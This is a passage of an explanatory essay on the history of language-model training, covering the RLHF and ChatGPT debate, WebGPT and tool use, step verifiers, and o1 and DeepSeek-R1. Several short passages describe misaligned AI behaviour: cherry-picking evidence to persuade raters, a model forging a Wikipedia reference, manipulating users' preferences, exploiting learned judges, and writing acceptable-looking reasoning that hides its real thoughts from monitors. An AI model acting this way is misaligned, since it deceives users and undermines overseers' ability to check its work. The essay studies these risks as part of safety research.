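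These estimates are for ChatGPT. Estimating the effect of RLHF requires multiplying them by RLHF's share of ChatGPT's success and by the chance that nobody else would have supplied something similar at about the same time. Habryka thought RLHF's share was at least half, which gives 4 to 16 weeks before multiplying by the second factor. Christiano thought both factors were small.

#### Was RLHF the difference?

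Habryka's first premise was too strong. ChatGPT descended from GPT-3.5, a better base model than GPT-3. It was also free and had a convenient chat window, whereas the earlier models were mainly for developers. Since at least March 2022, OpenAI had offered text-davinci-002, which used the newer base model and no reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Its successor, text-davinci-003, added RLHF and came out a few days before ChatGPT. One commenter who had worked with these models most days for a year found the difference between the original GPT-3 and 002 much clearer than the difference between 002 and 003. Another had found conversations with 002 unimpressive and noticed the improvement in ChatGPT at once.

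According to commenters, human feedback had shaped even 002, because OpenAI had trained it to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest.

In OpenAI's own comparison, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, so the later stages of training made a real difference. LIMA, published four months after Christiano's post, is better evidence that supervised training is nearly as good, because 1,000 demonstrations were enough to compete with a model trained by RLHF. But its base model was different, and its raters may have missed errors. Zhou and colleagues also warn that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. For a company with millions of users, the unsafe responses could matter more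 than average quality.

#### The evidence from Sydney

The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 seemed to settle the point. It became notorious under its internal name, Sydney, for hostile and erratic conversations. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced an "economically unviable" product, and predicted that Microsoft would have to adopt RLHF to fix it.

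Others in the thread thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. It often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although they had no RLHF either. Sydney also read web pages, where users planted text to provoke it.

Later events further weaken Sydney as evidence. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, so comparing it with ChatGPT also compares two base models. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns, and it kept the product running, which does not fit the description "unviable". Sydney does suggest that careless training of a strong model can embarrass its owner, but it can't show how well careful supervised training would have worked. Gwern's account of the training was also a guess.

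#### Would others have built it?

Habryka said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which shared much of its staff with the original OpenAI team. DeepMind did describe Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and was one of Sparrow's senior authors, so it was hardly an independent discovery.

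Christiano's counterexample was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Neither claim is easy to check. Earlier uses of human feedback in translation and dialogue, along with FLAN and T0, make it likely that some other group would have reached a similar method within a few years, but they don't show that it would have been ready by November 2022.

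Christiano also conceded that starting early had helped less than hoped. The next steps in the safety plan, such as having models debate each other, turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than expected. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models.

Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such a large effect because people were underestimating language models, and that the release of GPT-4 would have corrected this at the latest. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted the same investment without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought that investment forward by at most about 15 weeks. It should have brought advanced AI forward by less, since advanced AI depends on more than money. Under the assumption about GPT-4, Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks looks too high for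 the release of ChatGPT, and Christiano's range looks more plausible.

This ceiling does not apply to RLHF itself, because OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4. Without it, both products would have had to rely on supervised training. The size of the delay depends on how well that would have worked with millions of users, some of them hostile. LIMA and URIAL suggest that most users would have been content with the ordinary answers, but they provide much less evidence about the worst answers.

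## Web browsing, citations and tools: WebGPT and its successors

Human feedback cannot make a model truthful if the raters miss its factual errors. In December 2021, three months before the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a web browser and required it to collect quotations supporting its answers, so that raters could catch errors by checking the answers against the evidence.

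### How WebGPT answers a question

The browser is text-only. At each step the model receives a summary containing the question, part of the current page and a record of its past actions, and it replies with a command. It can search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or quote a passage. The program saves each quotation with the page's title and domain. Only the summary carries over between steps. After at most 100 actions, the model receives the question and its quotations and writes an answer with numbered references.

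GPT-3 couldn't use this browser without training, because it didn't know the commands. The team proceeded in three steps:

1. Contractors answered questions with the same browser, and GPT-3 learned to imitate their commands. The team collected 6,209 of these demonstrations, mostly for questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
2. Contractors compared 21,548 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, as in RLHF.
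3. For each new question, the model browsed and answered 64 times, and the reward model picked the best answer.

Picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. It also requires 64 times as much browsing and writing per question.

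The fine-tuning achieved a compute-equivalent gain of over 13 with very little compute, but it required a lot of human labour. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, so the data represent over 5,000 hours of work.

People preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, even with WebGPT's references removed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. ("I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.) When the question was about smashing a mirror, GPT-3's answer with one standard prompt was that it brings seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that it can cause cuts. But another of WebGPT's answers was that the power of thought can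 make a wish come true.

### Citations as a form of oversight

Nakano and colleagues write that references let contractors judge factual accuracy "without engaging in a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Contractors only had to decide whether a claim was common knowledge or was supported by a reliable source. Even so, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only 73% of the time.

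Christiano and another alignment researcher, Beth Barnes, suggested the project, according to the paper. The project fits Christiano's plan to have AI systems help people judge.

Nakano and colleagues warned that training rewards whatever evidence convinces the raters, so a model can learn to cherry-pick. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. One remedy they suggest is debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides. They also worried that citations would make answers look more authoritative and lead users to trust them too much.

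The WebGPT paper also discusses the danger of giving models web access. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links. With access to online forms, "it could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference", and reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model ever tried it. The paper considers the risk from WebGPT itself very low, but argues that as models' capabilities increase, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for connecting them to the web.

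### Three laboratories in four months

Google and DeepMind published similar systems within months:

| | WebGPT (OpenAI, December 2021) | LaMDA (Google, January 2022) | GopherCite (DeepMind, March 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 137 billion | 280 billion |
| Search | Writes its own queries and browses pages | Writes its own queries and reads short extracts | Passes the user's question to Google |
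| Evidence shown | Quoted passages | A link | One word-for-word quotation |
| Source of first examples | People using the browser | People correcting the model's replies | The model's own answers, filtered by raters |

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes a dialogue model that drafts a reply and then checks it with a search system, a calculator and a translator. When a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, who was active until the late 1960s, although her first solo exhibitions were in the 1970s. The model searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" twice and got two extracts from a gallery's website, neither of which supported the claim. Its final reply left out Miró and said, with a link to the source, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before taking up sculpture. In tests, known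 sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world, and 65% of the replies that needed a link included one.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model whose output was restricted so that it could quote only text from the pages it had retrieved. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions from Reddit. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to over 90% and over 80%. Each test had only a little over 100 questions.

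An answer can be supported by a quotation and still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true and informative, compared with 21% for the original model without search. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. It always had to supply a quotation, and few web pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings.

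WebGPT did improve on its base model on this test. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer trustworthy sources, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned. The two projects scored their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that checking whether a source supports an answer isn't enough without also checking whether the source is trustworthy.

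Models that search the web would probably have arrived within a few months even without WebGPT, and the timing of other work is fairly strong evidence for this. Google could not have collected 40,000 turns of annotated conversation and trained LaMDA on them in the month after the WebGPT paper, so it must have started earlier. Menick and colleagues call WebGPT "partly concurrent" with their own work. Researchers had been combining language models with document retrieval since at least 2020, and Thoppilan and colleagues cite an earlier group that had connected dialogue models to a search engine.

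The case is weaker for quotations that help a rater check an answer. Both projects that used them had close ties to alignment research, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI, jointly supervised GopherCite. Google's larger team used links instead. Safety research may therefore have contributed more to how models present evidence than to their ability to find it.

### Tools for better scores

Other researchers soon gave models tools mainly to improve their performance. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this without any training, by putting one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B. Each example mixed thoughts, actions and observations. The model might plan what to look up (a thought), search Wikipedia (an action), and then use the text that comes back (an observation) in its next thought. On Fever, which tests whether a model can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim,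 ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for chain of thought.

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than chain of thought, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of chain of thought's errors and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, sometimes repeating the same steps over and over, and unhelpful search results disrupted its reasoning.

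ReAct also beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The cause of that gain is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test problems, not to mixing thoughts with actions.

Program-aided reasoning uses a computer program to do the calculation. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's Codex to solve word problems by writing short Python programs, which an interpreter then ran. This raised its GSM8K score from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0%. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a much larger one, chain of thought fell to 23.1%, while the programs still solved 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly the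 same with large numbers as with small ones, so most of the failures were in the arithmetic.

An interpreter does not help if the model sets up the problem wrongly. In one example, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. A model using chain of thought subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, so it answered 62 rather than 74. A program with the same mistake would also output 62. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends combining programs with a separate check of the solution.

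Meta's Toolformer learned when to call a tool from examples that it largely generated itself. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started with ordinary text and had GPT-J suggest places where a tool might help. One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A call to the calculator works like this:

1. Just before "29%", the model writes Calculator(400 / 1400) followed by an arrow.
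2. The arrow makes the surrounding program pause the model and do the division.
3. The program inserts the result, 0.29, into the text.
4. The model continues from there and writes "29%".

To choose training examples, the team measured how badly the model predicted the words after each suggested call. Let L⁺ be this error when the model sees the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the error without the result, either with the call alone or with no call at all, whichever is lower. They kept a call only if

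L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that they set for each tool. Seeing 0.29 makes "29%" much easier to predict, so a call like this one passes. The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the useful calls left in.

On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, compared with 7.5% for GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. Results like this explain Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain of over 20. With its tools switched off, it scored 14.8%, so a small part of the improvement came from the extra training. Toolformer could make only one tool call per answer and could not refine a search, and it scored lower than GPT-3 on general question answering.

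Small models could already benefit from tools. Schick and colleagues also tried Toolformer on the 2019 GPT-2 models and found that most tools began to help at about 775 million parameters. WebGPT's smallest version, with 760 million parameters, beat the full-sized GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. Suitable models therefore existed about two years before WebGPT. But WebGPT needed thousands of hours of human work, and Toolformer relied on prompting a model with a few examples, which became common only with GPT-3, so researchers in 2019 lacked more than a single idea.

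### More accurate or only more persuasive?

Cited sources are now a common feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) in *When Should I Trust This?* Running code is now just as common. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) uses a search engine and a code interpreter as its examples of tools when explaining how a ReAct agent works.

Access to search seems to improve answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared two anonymous answers to their own questions. A model without search did significantly worse on questions that called for it. A model with search did about as well as one without it in general chat, and better on factual questions. However, these votes measure preference, and users can misjudge accuracy.

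Voters also seem to have given credit for irrelevant citations. In a statistical model of the votes, these had a coefficient of 0.273, almost as high as the 0.285 for citations that supported their claims. The analysis is correlational, covers only about 800 conversations, and relies on a language model to judge whether each source supported the claim.

Other groups of readers were more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes on answers based on scientific literature and found a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and trusted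 answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

The citations are often unreliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on long research reports and found that their links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. Accuracy fell when the models searched more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two benchmarks. On the first, the cited page supported the claim 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. On the second, which is harder, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

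Citations can help readers catch such errors only if readers look at them. In the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), overreliance on the model's answers was lower when sources were listed, but participants opened any of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had vetted those sources, so seeing a reputable name may have accounted for much of the difference. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people answers with various signs of confidence or sources. These had a small effect on how accurate an answer seemed, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

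Evidence is more useful when it is easy to inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) linked each claim about a dataset to the analysis behind it, which readers could view in a small window. With these links, participants judged correct claims to be more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, than they did with no explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), by contrast, an explanation written by a language model led people to miss more errors, apparently because it also told them what to conclude.

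OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors to spend about ten minutes on each comparison and to rate the sources. A chatbot user who glances at the links does very little of that checking, so citations can work well as a training method and still give ordinary users more confidence than the answers deserve.

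## Checking answers and reasoning steps: from verifiers to reasoning models

WebGPT picked the best of 64 answers using a reward model trained on thousands of human comparisons. In mathematics, feedback takes less human effort because a program can compare a final number with the answer key. Two months before the WebGPT paper, some of the same OpenAI researchers had used answer keys to train a verifier.

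### Choosing among 100 solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, started from the weakness that a language model had no way of going back to fix a mistake. Judging by GPT-3 models of different sizes, they estimated that fine-tuning alone would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% of GSM8K. They let the model make many attempts instead, and trained a second model to choose among them:

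1. Fine-tune GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems, with only two passes through the data.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and mark each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier on these solutions to predict, after every token, whether the answer will turn out right.
4. For a new problem, write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

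Using a verifier raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because the verifier memorised their answers before learning to recognise correct reasoning.

The verifier could also mistake a wrong solution for a right one. Accuracy rose until the model was writing about 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall, presumably because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that looks right. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it relied on coarse cues more than on checking the mathematics. Its training data also labeled solutions by their final answer alone, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were marked correct.

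### Marking the steps

The obvious remedy is to mark the reasoning as well as the answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, compared the two kinds of marking using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. In outcome-based training, the model or verifier learns only whether final answers are right. In process-based training, it learns from the steps, either by imitating solutions that people wrote or from people's judgements of the model's solutions. Annotators made these judgements by marking the first major mistake in each solution, which gave 9,856 labelled steps.

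| Training of the model | How it picks from 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Verifier trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Verifier trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
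| Imitating written solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Feedback on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as feedback on reasoning steps, and it needed far less human input, a few tokens per question instead of hundreds for a written solution. But it left more errors in the reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, but only after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

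A verifier trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it found recognising a good step easier than working out the answer. Using this verifier instead of the answer key as the reward cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The error rates for reasoning are also noisy. The 3.5% in the last row would be 0.5% if it counted only mistakes that both raters noticed, and 6.5% if it counted mistakes that either rater noticed.

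In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and contractors judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of these solutions. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite a wrong answer, because the verifier must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels collected without this selection.

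The resulting verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. Ten steps at 98% each give 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, but if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to about 0.17.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when this verifier chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It outperformed both a verifier trained on final answers and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step verifier's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer verifier and 61.3% for the majority vote.

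The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the kind of feedback. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large step verifier in place of human labellers, and trained small verifiers on identical solutions with different kinds of feedback. Feedback on steps gave better results at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because Uesato's team had so few step labels.

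This took little computation, but Davidson and colleagues point out that the labels took a lot of human labour. Later researchers automated the labelling. One method, which *LeanPRM* (2026) describes in a survey of earlier work, is to continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often the continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

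### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Both teams also had a safety reason for marking steps, and both cite a 2022 essay, *Supervise process, not outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought. A system rewarded for outcomes may reach them in ways nobody wanted. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which could learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its merits, an action would get no reward for changing their preferences later, so training would not encourage such nudging.

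Lightman and colleagues add that grading each step directly rewards reasoning that people approve of, and that such reasoning should be easier to understand. Because grading steps also raised scores, they speak of a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers would adopt the safer method for its performance alone. OpenAI advertised the same benefit in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023).

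Lightman and colleagues trained the verifier but deliberately left out reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions. They showed that step labels make a better verifier. They predicted, but did not test, that a model trained against that verifier would reason in ways people endorse. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the real reasoning may happen inside the network, where nobody can grade it.

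Marking steps also requires people who understand them. A program can score the layout of a computer chip by its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues therefore expect process-based feedback to depend on better human understanding, perhaps with help from AI systems that debate each other.

Written critiques are a simpler form of help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) fine-tuned language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The larger models could also improve their own summaries by revising them in response to their own critiques, so a tool for overseeing models also made them better at the task. Lightman and colleagues used similar data in mathematics. Before training the large verifier,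 they trained its base model on about 1.5 billion extra tokens of mathematical text, a third of which came from data on grading critiques.

Critics may also cope better with hard problems. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step verifiers typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

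### Where o1 came from

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Part of its history begins with a prompt that the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo showed on slides from 2021 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk to members of OpenAI's forum. The prompt asked for the total weight of potatoes sold by a shop that sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, with each bag weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it correctly answered 322. This supports Christiano's claim that people inside OpenAI knew about chain of thought before Google's researchers published it.

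The trick was unreliable, and models could not keep it up for long. There was also little written reasoning to train on. Parascandolo and others hoped to solve these problems by letting a model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

Hunter Lightman spent most of the next few years on mathematics at OpenAI, where researchers built several special-purpose systems. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman describes how a model trained with the new method outscored all of those systems. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and reconsidered its approach. Lightman had doubted that a model that only predicts the next token would ever do this. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had described the inability to correct errors as a basic weakness of such models. Noam Brown, also on the team,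 says that a lot of the earlier research had failed.

In 2025 Brown said, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that reasoning models could have come earlier, but that the same training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. The experiments at DeepMind show how much the base model matters. The Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method, had a model write solutions and then fine-tuned it on those with the right answer. With this method, GPT-J solved about 11% of GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues used nearly the same procedure on their 70-billion-parameter model, which then solved 64% with one answer per problem. Rewarding right answers was therefore a known idea two years before o1, and the early results were poor partly because the base model was weak.

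People at OpenAI disagreed about how close the breakthrough was and how much it mattered. Brown expected it to take a long time, while Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, thought it might not be that hard. One colleague left for a competitor after the discovery but before the announcement, and later told Brown that it had not seemed like a big deal. That changed when the competitor's staff saw o1 and rearranged their research around it.

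### How the training works

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the results to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and shows scores rising with both more training and more time to think. Outsiders guessed at the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers believed o1 had learned from step-by-step examples written by people, as in the 2023 paper. Parascandolo's account suggests that such examples were not central, though the team may have used some to start with. Another reconstruction, *o1 a technical primer*, rejects the idea that OpenAI programmed in skills such as correcting mistakes, and quotes Brown saying that the model was working them out by itself.

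The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method openly in January 2025, in the paper on DeepSeek-R1. The first version, R1-Zero, started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and learned without any worked solutions. For each question the model writes 16 answers, as lecture slides from Stanford (2026) note. A program checks the final result of each, by comparing numbers or running tests on code, and gives a reward r. Training then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

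advantage of an answer = (its r − average r of the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

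R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one answer per problem. Its answers grew longer as it became more accurate, although the reward did not depend on length. Its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the final R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then added further stages.

This recipe keeps the written steps and answer key of Cobbe and colleagues but drops the verifier, at least for mathematics and code. DeepSeek tried rewarding steps but gave up after finding that steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model learns to exploit any learned judge it trains against. Later papers agree about the last problem. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step verifiers as the main reward because of it, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says they bring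 back a weakness that rule-based checks had removed.

Verifiers remained in use for choosing among finished answers. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% by using a learned scorer to rank 1,000 attempts.

The safety argument nearly reversed. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers wanted to reward reasoning that people endorse. With o1, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", because people can monitor a model's thoughts for signs of manipulation only if the model is free to express them unaltered. A model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may just learn to write it. However, OpenAI still influenced the reasoning to some extent, since it also says that it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them.

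### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so R1's method can only work on questions that the model sometimes gets right already. This raises the question of whether the training creates new capabilities or elicits existing ones by making them dependable.

Researchers usually test this by counting attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, then

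pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10%. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 rises to 60%. With 50 attempts per problem, the base model is expected to solve 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, of the problems at least once, while the trained model still solves 60%. The base model overtakes the trained one at the ninth attempt. Training has made the model six times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve four problems that it could solve before.

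Cobbe and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021. As they fine-tuned their model for longer, a single answer became more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of 100 sampled answers was right fell sharply. They stopped after two passes through the training data because the verifier needed a varied set of solutions to choose from.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. The base models could already solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did let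 a model solve problems that it had not solved before.

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used no further training. Their method samples whole answers from the base model in proportion to pᵅ, where p is the model's probability for the answer and α is greater than 1. With α at 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is slow because the program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and compares the versions. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning and sometimes beat it, while producing more varied answers. At least for those models, much of what reinforcement learning had added was a preference for answers that were already likely under the base model.

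Elicitation might work best in mathematics and code, because base models have seen a great deal of both. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks in which a model has to use tools over many turns, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. It compares 14 open base models with the finished versions from the same developers. The base models used a simple scaffold, made up of a short general prompt and a program that tolerated badly formatted tool calls. On one benchmark, this scaffold alone raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49%.

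With enough attempts, the base models overtook the finished ones in most settings. These are the results for the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 in the shop, with 128 attempts at each task:

| | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model overtook the finished one after only about three attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter version, 128 were not enough.

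The "sharpening tax" in the title measures how much more a base model gains from extra attempts than the finished model does. It was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the base model solves fewer tasks than the finished one. For example, a base model that climbs from 10% to 60% with extra attempts gains more than a finished model that climbs from 50% to 70%, but it ends lower.

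The study is limited evidence about reasoning models for two reasons. The finished models had gone through every kind of post-training, which their developers don't fully disclose, so the loss may not come from reinforcement learning alone. The main comparison also had the models' thinking mode switched off. Oh and colleagues also found that the loss is partly avoidable. When they adjusted sampling randomness to each task's difficulty during training, models improved on both single and repeated attempts.

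#### The case for new abilities

The strongest contrary result comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Studies that use short training runs on familiar mathematics could easily miss these gains.

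A second objection is that pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes when a test checks only the final answer, since a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit it by chance. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained models kept their lead at large k on difficult mathematics. This weakens Yue and colleagues' evidence from competitions with short numerical answers. It matters less for Oh and colleagues, whose benchmarks check what the model does along the way.

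The two camps may be describing the same process, one looking at single skills and the other at whole tasks. Suppose a task needs five skills in a row and a model manages each of them 10% of the time. It completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts, so even a test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly record a failure. If training on easier tasks raises each skill to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. The original model already had every skill, so it is fair to say that training elicited each one. But no one could have got a solution to the whole task from that model in a realistic number of attempts. Li and Liu would call the skills a "tail" of rare behaviour and the task a barrier.

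Present evidence suggests that most of the early gain from reinforcement learning comes from eliciting abilities the model already had, especially in mathematics. Long training on varied tasks probably adds new abilities too, but pass@k with a few hundred attempts can't measure how much.

Coverage is also less useful in practice than these graphs suggest, because the right attempt still has to be recognised. A version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points using a learned scorer and tests to choose its submissions, and would have averaged 156 by choosing them at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Many of the points it missed with 50 submissions were therefore in programs it could write but couldn't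 pick out.

### The growing cost

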